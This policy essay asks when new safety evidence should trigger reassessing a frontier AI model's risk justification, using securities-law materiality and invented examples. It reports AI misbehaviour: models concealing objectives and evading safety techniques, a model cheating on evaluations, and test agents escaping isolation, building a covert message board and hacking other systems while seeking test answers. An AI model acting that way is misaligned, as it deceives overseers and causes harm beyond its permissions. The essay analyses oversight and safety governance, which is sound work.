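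The headline figures look worse for the biology developer than they are. A way round its filter would probably count as a security vulnerability, which is one kind of system failure. The category that covers cyberattacks and weapons is also among the six that companies disclosed most often. Investors hear about such dangers in general terms, but they have little reason to follow a particular flaw, especially at a large company. Amazon had warned of the relevant risk type before only 8 of its 150 incidents, and Apple before 12 of 72. One explanation the researchers offer is that a single incident is too small to matter to a company of that size.

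Suppose two developers sell identical biology models, and each expects a weakness in its model to cost $20 million in lawsuits. If one company is worth $1 billion and the other $1 trillion, the loss is 2 per cent of the first company's value but only 0.002 per cent of the second's, which a reasonable investor could ignore. People who might catch a resulting disease face the same danger from both models.

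Companies also rarely updated their warnings. In the 845 cases where a company disclosed the type of risk both before and after the incident, it left the relevant passage unchanged 45 per cent of the time. In another 44 per cent, it changed the wording without adding anything about that type of risk. An investor who already knows that filters can fail may not need to hear about each failure, but the staff responsible for a safety justification do, because the justification may depend on how often the filter fails.

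Companies' other public documents have similar gaps. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) compared the risks acknowledged in the annual reports, websites and AI policies of 200 of the world's largest companies with the judgements of 272 experts. Almost no company acknowledged dangerous capabilities, which the experts ranked among the most severe risks. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85 per cent acknowledged discrimination but only 15 per cent acknowledged misalignment, the risk that an AI system pursues goals its developer did not intend. The sample left out several leading developers that were not publicly traded at the time.

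### Anthropic's warnings to investors

Financial and impact materiality overlap more at a company whose main product is the source of the danger. Anthropic published a 335-page filing for a share sale on 26 October 2026 and devoted nearly a third of it to risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The company warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

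Some of the more specific warnings would interest a safety researcher as much as an investor. Anthropic's models write much of its code and do a growing share of its research, including safety research, so misaligned behaviour inside the company "could undermine that work". The company also wrote that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, such as by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". If Anthropic discovered that one of its main alignment tests no longer worked, investors might worry about its products and reputation, while safety staff would have to check which of their conclusions relied on it.

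The overlap ends when the harm exceeds what the company could pay. Nolan quotes a warning that no single insurer, and potentially not even the whole industry, may be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Since a shareholder can lose no more than she invested, greater severity stops adding to financial materiality at about the point where frontier safety frameworks become most important.

A fact can also matter to investors without affecting safety. Anthropic warned in its IPO filing that its positions on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). A shareholder would want to know if a government were about to retaliate against the company, but the news would give safety staff no reason to retest a model.

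Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing presents harms only as possible costs to Anthropic. He points out that it does not mention deskilling, in which people lose abilities because they rely on AI, and proposes that the company publish a separate "Public Risk Statement". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that Anthropic played down the danger to sound like a normal company. Chakravorti's objection would apply to almost any prospectus, since companies write them for people deciding whether to buy shares. Mowshowitz's is more serious, because investors in an AI developer also need a candid account of the danger.

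### Four readers of one report

The researcher's report is harder to classify if the biology developer's safety justification allowed for failures in up to 10 per cent of attempts. She succeeded in three of fifty attempts, or 6 per cent, which is within that limit and gives the engineer who wants to dismiss the report a better argument. Four people who might replace the investor in the test would read the report differently.

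| Reader | What the reader is deciding | Likely view of the report |
|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher | Whether the evidence still supports the developer's conclusion | Probably important, because fifty attempts are too few to establish that the rate is below 10 per cent |
| Official who accepted the risk | Whether to stand by that decision | Perhaps unimportant, because the result is within the limit |
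| Regulator | Whether the developer is meeting its legal duties | Important if the same phrasing works on other companies' models, or if the developer ignored the report |
| Member of the public | Whether she is willing to live with the danger | Important, because someone got help with a pathogen |

The safety researcher knows how to interpret the percentage. She would know that if the filter's true failure rate were 12 per cent, fifty attempts would still produce three or fewer successes about 13 per cent of the time. She would also read the partial answers to see whether they contained a difficult step or only textbook material. But her curiosity may lead her to treat a result as important because it is surprising or publishable, even if it has little bearing on whether the model is safe enough to sell.

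The official knows better than anyone what the decision depended on. He may remember whether 10 per cent was a firm limit or a guess that nobody expected to matter. But he would have to question his own decision, perhaps after the company had started earning money from the model. A "reasonable official" standard would reduce the bias this creates, but the imagined official would have no memories, so like everyone else he would need a written justification to know what the decision depended on.

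A regulator sees several developers and can notice a weakness they share. However, her decision depends on too many things besides risk to be a good model for a reassessment trigger. She might care about a report because it exposes a gap in the law or would make a useful test case, and she might ignore a serious flaw that broke no rule.

The member of the public has the strongest moral claim, since she could be harmed and never agreed to a 10 per cent failure rate. But she lacks specialist knowledge, so she might be alarmed by an answer found in standard chemistry textbooks and reassured by a dull paragraph that explains how to do the hardest step in making a pathogen. A standard based on her reactions would depend on how frightening a report sounded.

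The best replacement for the reasonable investor is a reasonable safety researcher considering the official's decision. New information would be material if she would use her knowledge of the field to judge it important in deciding whether the written justification still supports accepting the risk. Tying the test to that decision excludes findings that are only scientifically interesting, and she can apply it without sharing the official's stake in the answer. The public's interest determines which harms she has to count. A regulator could still check the result, even though the test wouldn't be modeled on the regulator's judgment.

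Basing the test on the decision whether to withdraw the model would set the bar too high. Few findings justify withdrawal on the day they arrive, and many that eventually justify it need investigation first.

### Anthropic's "significantly redacted" clause

Anthropic already uses a test based on a safety researcher's judgment instead of an investor's, though for a different purpose. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company publishes its Risk Reports with some passages removed. It treats a report as "significantly redacted" if it removed information that "a reasonable external safety researcher would consider important" when judging the overall danger the models pose. The wording is close to the Supreme Court's in *TSC*, the case about the takeover of TSC Industries.

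| | Supreme Court in *TSC* | Anthropic's clause |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | Reasonable shareholder | Reasonable external safety researcher |
| Decision | How to vote | How to evaluate the overall level of risk |
| Required likelihood | "Substantial likelihood" that the reader would consider the fact important | None stated |
| Further condition | None | Someone with only the public version "could not meaningfully assess" whether they agree with Anthropic |

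The further condition makes Anthropic's test harder to meet. In *TSC*, leaving out an important fact was enough to meet the test. Anthropic could remove a test result that every safety researcher would consider important, and the report would still not count as significantly redacted if the remaining evidence let readers judge the conclusion for themselves. The clause also leaves unclear whether these readers are safety researchers or ordinary people, who might be unable to assess the conclusion even from the full report.

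The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body that Anthropic regularly briefs on risks, makes the finding. The "or" suggests that any one of them can make it. The external researcher is hypothetical and has no part in the decision. But at least 200 employees receive the unredacted report and can object if they think the public version hides too much.

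A finding of significant redaction leads to an outside review of the report only if the report also covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research, which GovAI called "a very high bar". The finding does not oblige the company to reassess anything. The clause appears word for word in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026 and introduced Risk Reports. The clause is therefore less than a year old and has had little time to gain a settled meaning.

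METR, which evaluates AI models, has applied a related test as a real outside reader. When it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) asked whether any of the five redactions were material to its own disagreements with the company. In a later review of a different report, METR (2026) promised to publish another version if Anthropic made changes that "materially affect our opinions". That promise makes reassessment depend on the opinion of an actual researcher.

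A real reader has the advantage that she can tell us what she considers important. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers four developers, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. Readers get a researcher's judgement of what is missing without seeing the confidential material. But METR's promise binds only METR. If a developer's duty to reassess depended on one organisation's opinions, the duty would change whenever that organisation's staff or priorities did, which is a good reason to keep the word "reasonable".

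### Experts disagree and have no share price

A sceptic could object that safety researchers are a poor substitute for investors because they disagree about far more. Investors disagree too, but the share price combines their opinions into one number, and those who are wrong lose money. A safety researcher who keeps raising false alarms, or who dismisses a real danger, may lose nothing. A developer who wanted to call almost any finding unimportant could probably find a respectable expert to agree, as could a critic who wanted to call it alarming.

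The objection rests partly on confusing disagreement about conclusions with disagreement about which evidence matters. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) states that the private version of the report was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, and it described that estimate as more likely too high than too low, but also said the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The figure matters because Anthropic's threshold for automated research depends largely on whether the pace of AI progress has doubled.

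In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have crossed an early warning threshold. The two organisations could disagree about the threshold and still agree that an estimate so close to two was important, because anyone deciding whether the threshold had been crossed would want to see it.

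Uncertainty can make evidence more important. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had "multiple plausible interpretations", and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. If one reasonable interpretation puts a model above a threshold and another puts it below, a careful reader has more reason to look again than if everyone agreed it was far below.

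Share prices also constrain the test less than the objection assumes, as the market's slow reaction to the heart-valve cases showed. Judges imagine a reasonable investor and argue about what she would think, and people can argue about a reasonable safety researcher in the same way.

Developers could also collect expert opinion before they need it. Saeri and colleagues used the judgements of 272 experts, who had rated each risk in three rounds. A developer could ask a smaller panel to rate twenty invented reports about its filter, some trivial and some alarming, and then compare real reports with the rated examples. Padfield proposes surveying investors for the same purpose, but a survey would suit safety researchers better because there are fewer of them and the questions are more technical.

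Some feedback is possible even without a market. Before the biology developer repeats the fifty attempts, each staff member could write down how many successes they expect. After thirty such reports, the company would know whose predictions to trust. This would work for filter failures, which are frequent and easy to count. Nobody can score a researcher's predictions about an epidemic that didn't happen, so the objection remains strong for the rarest and worst harms.

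### A draft definition

A policy could define material new information as follows:

> Information is new if the safety justification did not already account for it. It is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable safety researcher, independent of the developer and with access to the full justification, would consider it important in deciding whether the justification still supports accepting the model's risks. Importance depends on the probability and severity of harm to anyone the model may affect, judged on the evidence available at the time.

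Each phrase addresses a particular problem:

- "Did not already account for it" replaces the total mix, the information a shareholder already has. The test is whether the fact is new to the justification, so a warning that has sat unread in the company's inbox for a year still qualifies. If the justification is silent on a subject, any information about it counts as new, which gives developers a reason to write detailed justifications.
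- "Substantial likelihood" comes from *TSC* and suits a full reassessment, not a quick check. A developer with a panel can also treat the likelihood as the share of reasonable researchers who would consider the fact important. With nine members, it might decide that three votes are enough, so that a sceptical majority could not block a reassessment.
- "Reasonable safety researcher" requires enough knowledge to understand the finding. It excludes someone who thinks every flaw is a catastrophe, and also someone who ignores anything short of proof.
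- "Independent of the developer" matters even if the developer's own staff apply the definition, because they must imagine someone who gains nothing from keeping the model on sale. Anthropic has a similar rule for real reviewers, who may not have a financial interest in the company.
- "With access to the full justification" prevents a mistake that real outsiders can hardly avoid. The researcher who tested the biology model does not know whether the developer had assumed a failure rate of 10 per cent or one in a million, so she cannot tell how much her result changes.
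- "Would consider it important" works as it does in *TSC*, so the fact need not change the decision.
- "Whether the justification still supports accepting the model's risks" replaces the decision to buy, sell or vote. It excludes findings that are merely interesting to scientists, along with news that matters only to shareholders, such as a political quarrel.
- "Probability and severity" adopts the balancing from *Basic*, the case about secret merger talks. Unlike the SEC's "reasonably likely" standard, the definition sets no minimum probability.
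- "Anyone the model may affect" adopts impact materiality. Harm to strangers counts in full, even beyond the point at which the developer would be bankrupt.
- "On the evidence available at the time" follows the courts' rule against judging by hindsight, which protects careful developers but not lucky ones.

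## Applying the test to new safety evidence

The draft definition makes importance depend on the probability and severity of harm, but it gives staff no method for combining the two when a report arrives. One method is to turn the courts' balancing of probability and magnitude into a calculation.

### Expected harm and the safety margin

Let *L* be the size of a harm, *p*₀ the probability that the original justification gave it, and *p*₁ its probability given the new evidence. The evidence raises the expected harm by (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *L*. The developer compares this increase with its safety margin, the gap between the expected harm it estimated and the most it was willing to accept.

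The figures in this example are invented. The biology developer estimates a 1 in 100,000 chance each year that its model will help cause an epidemic that does $10 billion of damage, so the expected harm is $100,000 a year. The developer accepts up to $1 million a year, which leaves a margin of $900,000.

The outside researcher then reports her partial answers. Staff think there is a 20 per cent chance that the answers contain a hard step in making a pathogen. If they do, the chance of an epidemic is 1 in 5,000 and the expected harm is $2 million a year. If they don't, the expected harm stays at $100,000 a year. The probability-weighted average is $480,000, an increase of $380,000, which is within the margin. If an expert reads the answers and finds the hard step, the increase is $1.9 million, more than twice the margin.

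A developer should reassess before new evidence uses up the whole margin, because by that point it would already have passed its own limit. It could set the trigger at a quarter of the margin ($225,000), which would make the researcher's report material as it stands. The choice of a quarter is a judgement, but the developer can make it before any report arrives.

Many developers could not do this calculation. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), they mostly use capability thresholds, as proxies for the likelihood and severity of harm, to decide whether a risk is acceptable. A developer that sets no limit in dollars or lives has no numerical margin. The EU Code also lets providers describe risks in words, such as "unlikely" for probability and "high" for impact. Staff could then check whether new evidence moves a risk into another category, but a probability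 can change tenfold and still count as "unlikely".

The formula also misses evidence that makes an estimate less reliable without raising it. Suppose the developer discovers that its main test has been scoring answers wrongly, but can't tell whether the errors made the risk look higher or lower. Its best estimate might still be 1 in 100,000, so the increase would be zero, yet any competent safety researcher would want to run the test again.

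### Far-fetched reports

The calculation has a worse problem with very large harms. Suppose an anonymous email warns the developer, without evidence, that its model is secretly planning to destroy civilisation. Staff estimate the damage at $100 trillion and, reluctant to call the warning impossible, raise the probability by 1 in 50 million. The expected harm rises by $2 million, slightly more than it would if an expert had found the hard step in the researcher's answers. Even if staff raised the probability by only a thousandth as much, the sender could produce the same $2 million increase by threatening a harm a thousand times larger.

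Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) explains that Yudkowsky and Bostrom proposed it as a finite version of Pascal's argument for acting as if God exists. A stranger threatens someone with an astronomical punishment unless she hands over some money. She is almost certain the threat is empty, but the punishment is so large that the expected loss from refusing still exceeds the amount demanded.

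Estimates of what humanity could lose are so large that if a developer used one for *L*, almost every report would be material. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) cites Bostrom's estimate that a future civilisation might support the equivalent of 10⁵² human lives. Bostrom gave that figure only a 1 per cent chance of being right, but still concluded that reducing existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point would be worth far more than a billion lives.

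Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after engineers had warned that cold weather could make its seals fail. NASA's managers had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers at the agency put the risk at about 1 in 100. The expected harm is a thousand times higher with the engineers' figure, so the result of the calculation depended mainly on whose probability was used.

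Price accepts that Pascal's mugging is a reasonable objection. He replies that any practical answer has to rely on the expertise of the people raising the concern, and that the probabilities claimed for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". The second reply is a good answer to people who dismiss AI risk in general, but it doesn't help staff decide what to do with the email.

### Credibility, premises and the value of information

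A developer could ignore any report that fails a minimum standard of credibility. The standard might require a result that staff can check, a plausible account of how the harm would happen, or a source with relevant knowledge. The email has none of these. The "realistic prospect" test in *Geltl* is similar, although it sets a minimum for how likely the event must be, not how credible the report must be.

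The people who judge credibility may not want to hear the message. Managers at the company that supplied the shuttle's seals first accepted their engineers' advice to delay the launch, then overruled them under pressure from NASA. A standard based on the source would also exclude an employee who stays anonymous to keep her job, while admitting a famous professor's idle speculation. It is safer to judge the content, so an anonymous post with instructions for getting past the filter is credible enough to investigate because staff can try them.

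Another fix would be to count a report as material only if it undermines a premise stated in the safety justification. Engineers call a reason to doubt such a premise a defeater. *Defeater Cards* (2026) provides a form for recording each defeater, with fields for the claim it affects, its source, its severity and the event that triggers it. The biology developer could record the researcher's report against the premise that its filter stops at least 90 per cent of attempts. The email may contradict a premise about the model's goals, but it contains no evidence that undermines that premise.

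This test doesn't account for how much a premise matters. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) examines a safety case that argues both that a model lacks certain dangerous abilities and that controls would stop it from doing harm. Many of the defeaters would be fatal to the argument about abilities if it stood alone. They matter much less here because the case relies mostly on the controls, and according to the paper there is good reason to drop the argument about abilities altogether. A report could therefore invalidate a stated premise without making the model's risks any less acceptable.

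A justification can also depend on a premise that nobody wrote down. The draft definition partly deals with this by counting as new any information on a subject that the justification does not mention. A more detailed justification would state more of its premises, but staff would then have more to check. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) warns that safety cases designed for constant updating face "continuous evidence overload".

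The developer could also use a value-of-information test, reassessing if the chance that the reassessment changes its decision, multiplied by the loss avoided, is greater than the cost. In the biology example, there is a 20 per cent chance of finding a flaw whose repair would avoid $1.9 million of expected harm in the next year, so looking is worth $380,000. That easily justifies spending $5,000 to repeat the researcher's attempts or $30,000 for an expert to read the answers, but not $2 million for a full reassessment. In the email example, if a reassessment had only a 1 in 100 chance of uncovering a real plot, the value of looking would fall from $2 million to $20,000.

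This test also fails when the harm is large enough, since multiplying *L* by a thousand raises that $20,000 to $20 million. It also rewards managers who are determined to keep the model on sale whatever they learn, because no evidence can change their decision and so no evidence is worth collecting. The developer should therefore consider what a reasonable official would decide. Even then, the test is stricter than the draft definition, under which a fact can be important without changing the outcome. If the filter stops 94 per cent of attempts and a justification puts the figure at 99 per cent, people who rely on the document have good reason to want it corrected, even if the model stays on sale.

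| Report | Minimum credibility | Stated premise | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three successes in fifty attempts | Passes, because staff can repeat them | Depends on the failure rate assumed | Justifies a quick check but not yet a full reassessment |
| Anonymous email without evidence | Fails | Fails | Fails, unless the claimed harm is even larger |
| Anonymous post with instructions that staff can try | Passes only if the standard concerns content | Passes if the instructions work | Justifies a quick check |
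| Fault in one of two tests, either of which would support release | Passes | Passes | Fails if the other test is sound |

The tests work better together. Staff could use a low standard of credibility, based on content, to decide which reports get a quick check. The premise test could then require a full reassessment if the check undermined something the justification depended on. If a report affects no clear premise, or only a minor one, staff could use the value of information to decide how much further to investigate it.

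### Three near misses in a million sessions

Staff will often have too little evidence to be sure that a premise is wrong. Suppose the developer's justification assumes one near miss per million sessions. A near miss is a dangerous answer that gets past the filter before a second safeguard catches it. The first million sessions include three near misses.

If near misses are rare and independent, their number follows a Poisson distribution. When the average is *r*, the chance of exactly *k* near misses is *e*⁻ʳ*r*ᵏ/*k*!, where *k*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *k*. The table compares the assumed average of one with an average of three.

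| Near misses in a million sessions | Chance if the average is one | Chance if the average is three |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.8% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 36.8% | 14.9% |
| 2 | 18.4% | 22.4% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 22.4% |
| 4 or more | 1.9% | 35.3% |

If the justification is right and the average is one, the chance of three or more near misses is about 8 per cent (6.1 per cent for exactly three plus 1.9 per cent for more). This is above the conventional 5 per cent threshold, so the result is not statistically significant. But exactly three near misses are about 3.7 times as likely with an average of three as with an average of one (22.4 divided by 6.1), so the data are clearly evidence for the higher rate.

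The 8 per cent is not the chance that the justification is right, which also depends on what staff believed beforehand. Suppose they gave an 80 per cent chance to a true rate of one and a 20 per cent chance to a rate of three. After the three near misses, the chance of the higher rate rises to 48 per cent. If they had initially given the higher rate a 5 per cent chance, it would rise to 16 per cent.

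The conclusion does not depend on the choice to test a rate of three. A sceptic could fairly object that staff chose that rate because three near misses had occurred, and that no other rate fits the data better. But the data also favour a rate of two over one, by 2.9 to 1. They favour a rate of one over ten by about 8 to 1, so staff have reason to worry about a moderate error but little reason to fear an enormous one.

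Engineers in other fields have methods for such small numbers. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes a common approach that starts by treating every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then updates on the data. For three failures in a million trials, this gives almost exactly four failures per million, while dividing failures by trials gives three. Both estimates are well above the one per million that the justification assumed.

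Whether the near misses are material depends on the developer's limit. If the limit is two per million, there may be an even chance that the model has exceeded it, and a reasonable safety researcher would surely consider that important. If the limit is twenty per million, a rate of three is well within it, and correcting the estimate can probably wait for the next scheduled report. The Supreme Court allowed for the same kind of judgement in *Matrixx* when it declined to require statistical significance.

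The developer could wait for another million sessions. If three more near misses occurred, the total of six in two million would be statistically significant, because six or more would happen less than 2 per cent of the time at the assumed rate. But by waiting, the developer would have exposed the public to three more near misses, any of which the second safeguard might have failed to catch.

The biology developer could also fix the flaws behind the three near misses and restart the count from zero. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites a result by Littlewood and Wright that suggests this is too generous. When testing safety-critical software, it is more conservative to keep the failure in the record and assume that the fix changed nothing. Even if the developer kept its three near misses in the count, and the next million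 sessions had none, the combined data would still favour the original rate of one per million over a rate of three per million by about 2 to 1.

Staff should also check what they are counting. Three near misses from one user trying the same trick may be a single event. A higher count may also come from a better monitor that catches near misses the old one overlooked. The danger would then be no greater than before, but the justification would have underestimated it from the start, which can be as important as an increase in danger.

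### Small reports that add up

A developer can miss a serious problem by judging each report separately. Suppose staff think there is a 1 per cent chance that the filter has a serious flaw that would add $1.9 million a year to the expected harm. Five different users then each report something odd. Each report is twice as likely if the flaw exists as if it does not.

| Evidence | Chance of a serious flaw | Increase in expected harm per year |
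|---|---|---|
| One report | 2% | about $19,000 |
| Five independent reports | 24% | about $445,000 |
| Five reports that all repeat one forum post | 2% | about $19,000 |

With a trigger of $225,000, none of the five independent reports is material alone, but together they are. Adding up five separate increases of $19,000 would give $95,000, which is wrongly below the trigger, because independent reports multiply the odds of a flaw. Each report doubles those odds, so five reports raise them from 1:99 to 32:99, or from a 1% chance to about 24%.

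The last row shows why staff must look at where reports come from. A developer with 200 reports a year can also find five that seem to form a pattern by chance. It can reduce this risk by filing each report under the premise it affects when it arrives, before anyone suspects a pattern, and by also counting the reports under that premise that don't fit the pattern. The fields in *Defeater Cards* for the affected claim and the source would be enough for this. Staff should measure the total change in the estimate since the last full assessment. Otherwise, they will compare each new report with an estimate that earlier reports have already raised.

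The SEC's staff told companies to consider accounting errors both individually and together, and the EU Code contains a weaker version of this idea. One of its recitals says that information leading up to a serious incident is "often dispersed and may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented", so the Code calls for providers to have processes for tracking it beforehand. Once a serious incident has occurred, the provider must report related patterns from its monitoring, such as aggregate data on near misses. Measure 7.6 does not expressly require a provider to consider small reports together before a serious incident, although several of them combined could give it reasonable grounds for an update.

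### A better test of an unchanged model

A new testing method can reveal that a model is more capable than its developer thought. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the biology model completed 20 of 100 laboratory-planning tasks before release, and that the developer's limit is 40. The developer recognized that its tests might have missed up to 15 points of ability, so its justification allowed for a score that could be as high as 35. A researcher then finds a better way to prompt the model, which now completes 30 tasks.

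The result is material even though 30 is within the range the justification allowed for, because the developer would have to reassess which allowance is right. The original allowance was for ability that nobody had yet found. If the developer still thinks its tests could be missing 15 points, the model may be able to complete 45 tasks, which is over the limit. If the new method has found most of the hidden ability, an allowance of 5 points might be enough, and the possible score would still be 35.

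OpenAI uses much the same reasoning in its governance framework, which treats the result of a single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's abilities. It also reports that it has treated some models as having crossed a capability threshold, without direct evidence that they had, because it could not rule this out.

OpenAI did so again in August 2026 with Astra, then an upcoming model. Astra was a new model rather than an old one under a better test, but the question was similar. OpenAI announced that preliminary test results were strong enough that it could not rule out "Critical" cybersecurity capability, the level at which a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. It paused much of the work on Astra until it could meet stricter security requirements. After further tests, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did reach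 the Critical level.

The better argument for acting early is that a model at that level could do serious damage during the testing meant to confirm the level. The later tests do not by themselves prove that acting early was right, since a decision can be reasonable even if the danger turns out to be small. "Cannot rule out" would be a poor standard if staff applied it without evidence, because nobody can rule anything out completely. Unlike the email's author, OpenAI had strong test results to support its doubts.

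Sometimes a test shows only that nobody can measure the ability. According to Fortune (2026), METR could not confidently assess the abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model tried to cheat so often. This finding gives no new value for *p*₁, so the expected-harm formula would be little help. But under the draft definition, the finding would be material to any justification that relied on such measurements.

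### An incident at another developer

The biology developer might read that a competitor's filter has failed. Under the draft definition, this news is material only if it is important to the developer's own justification, whereas Measure 7.6, read literally, makes every such incident material. A reasonable safety researcher would want to know whether the two companies share whatever failed. If both buy the filter from the same supplier, the competitor's failure is nearly as informative as one at the developer itself. If the competitor switched its filter off by accident, the developer only needs to check that its own is on.

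The developer will seldom know enough to answer this at first, because companies publish few details of their incidents, sometimes for good security reasons. But checking its own records for the same problem usually takes little effort, so even a modest chance of finding it justifies the search. After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into another company's systems during testing, Anthropic and Meta both said that their models had also hacked real-world systems before release, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). All three companies had relied on test environments that failed to contain their models.

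A competitor's failure can also make a model look safer. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* reports that many organisations now measure "marginal risk", the danger a model adds compared with some baseline. If the baseline is what other companies' models already make possible, a competitor raises it by releasing a dangerous model without a filter. The marginal risk of the biology model then falls, although the model is as dangerous as before and people face more danger overall. A developer should therefore record its baseline in the justification and treat a change in the baseline as a reason to reassess the model, even when the change lowers the model's marginal risk.

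### The OpenAI-Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models with some of their usual safeguards removed. The models were supposed to stay isolated from the internet, but they got out and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, while looking for answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company had never meant to release.

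The incident was clearly material by the time OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. OpenAI (2026) wrote that the incident "implies these theoretical capabilities do apply in real-world settings", which would undermine any justification that treated strong test results as merely theoretical. It is harder to decide when the evidence first became material, because OpenAI had received several earlier warnings.

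| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI had seen | Material under the draft definition? |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Probably, if a justification relied on isolation |
| 27 June | A security alert led staff to agents using the message board | Yes, especially together with the observations from May |
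| 5 July | Security staff responded to an outage that the agents had caused, and later rebuilt the affected service | Yes, because the repair did not explain why the agents had behaved this way |
| 19 to 21 July | Staff stopped test runs and traced the Hugging Face breach to OpenAI's models | Yes |

The better view is that the observations were already important in May, because the tests depended on isolation and the agents had been seen breaking it. Staff could have seen the behaviour as one more example of reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well, and OpenAI notes that most such tricks are simple shortcuts. Even then, a reasonable safety researcher would have wanted an explanation without foreseeing the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI also concluded that some of the early signals should have led to a faster response, but it did so "with the benefit of hindsight",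 which the draft definition excludes.

The evidence was also spread among different people, and a rule for adding up small signals cannot work if nobody receives them all. The leaders responsible for the July response did not know about the message board or understand the significance of the agents' communication, although an internal team had seen both kinds of behaviour in May.

Axios reports that on-call staff decided on 27 June that the evaluation did not need to be stopped. This may have been defensible as an urgent operational decision, but it did not settle whether the reasons for trusting the test environment still held. A developer should record the decision about stopping a test separately from the decision about whether those reasons still hold, since staff can reasonably let a test continue for an hour while others re-examine the reasons for running it.

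The July repair illustrates the danger of disregarding earlier failures after a fix. OpenAI closed a known security hole, rebuilt the service and resumed its tests. By 8 July, the agents had found new ways to communicate and to reach the internet. Staff would have had more reason to keep the tests paused if they had still counted the earlier failures and assumed that the underlying behaviour had not changed.

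The incident also exposes a gap in the draft definition, which compares new information with a safety justification. A developer may not have written one for a research model it never plans to release. OpenAI's governance framework applies "in some cases" to models used only inside the company. A reassessment trigger would also have to cover internal testing, and the developer would need to write down why it considers the test environment safe enough.

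For the most serious alerts, OpenAI now requires staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). This puts the burden of proof on the person who wants to continue and avoids a long argument about whether an alert is material. The company estimates that the monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the model activity it covers. That is a lot of computing power, but pausing a test for an hour is much less burdensome than a full reassessment, so a low threshold makes sense.

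### OpenAI's revision of its Preparedness Framework

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it would revise its Preparedness Framework, citing the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra. It wrote that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the existing framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that the company described the changes as part of a broader tightening of standards, not simply a reaction to the breach.

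In an earlier post about the framework, OpenAI had described "an ongoing commitment to reassess safeguards if new evidence emerges". That commitment has no materiality threshold, so, read literally, it required a reassessment after the observations in May. But nobody can reassess safeguards after every piece of evidence, so staff have to choose a threshold themselves. A clearer trigger might have helped the team that saw the first signs explain why those signs mattered.

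Under the EU Code, the breach could undermine the justification for a particular model, the whole framework, or both. Several safeguards had not covered internal tests at all. This is a weakness in the framework, not just a mistake with one model, so it could affect every model the company tests.

The announcement is also some evidence of how important OpenAI considered the incident, much as the insiders' share purchases were in *Texas Gulf Sulphur*. The company's actions are stronger evidence than its words. It paused part of its training for two weeks and put its largest planned run of that kind on hold, which delayed its work in a competitive market. The concerns about Astra explain some of this, and public criticism could as well, so the revision alone doesn't show how much weight OpenAI gave to the breach.

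A competitor's decision to rewrite its policy would rarely be material to the biology developer by itself, because it contains little information about the biology model, but the findings behind the decision could be material. If the developer tests its model in an environment it assumes is sealed, OpenAI's account of agents getting out is a reason to check that assumption.

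## Who decides disputes over materiality

A good definition of "material" would narrow the disagreement between the biology developer's two engineers without ending it. If one still thinks the researcher's report calls for a reassessment and the other doesn't, somebody has to decide. In securities law, a disputed judgement can pass from managers to auditors, regulators, a judge and finally a jury, whereas a dispute about AI risk may never reach anyone beyond the managers.

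### From the company to the jury

Suppose the developer has shareholders, and its next annual report will say that its own tests found no way past the filter. The researcher's message arrives a week before publication. The report's statement is still literally true, because she doesn't work for the company, but it may now be a half-truth.

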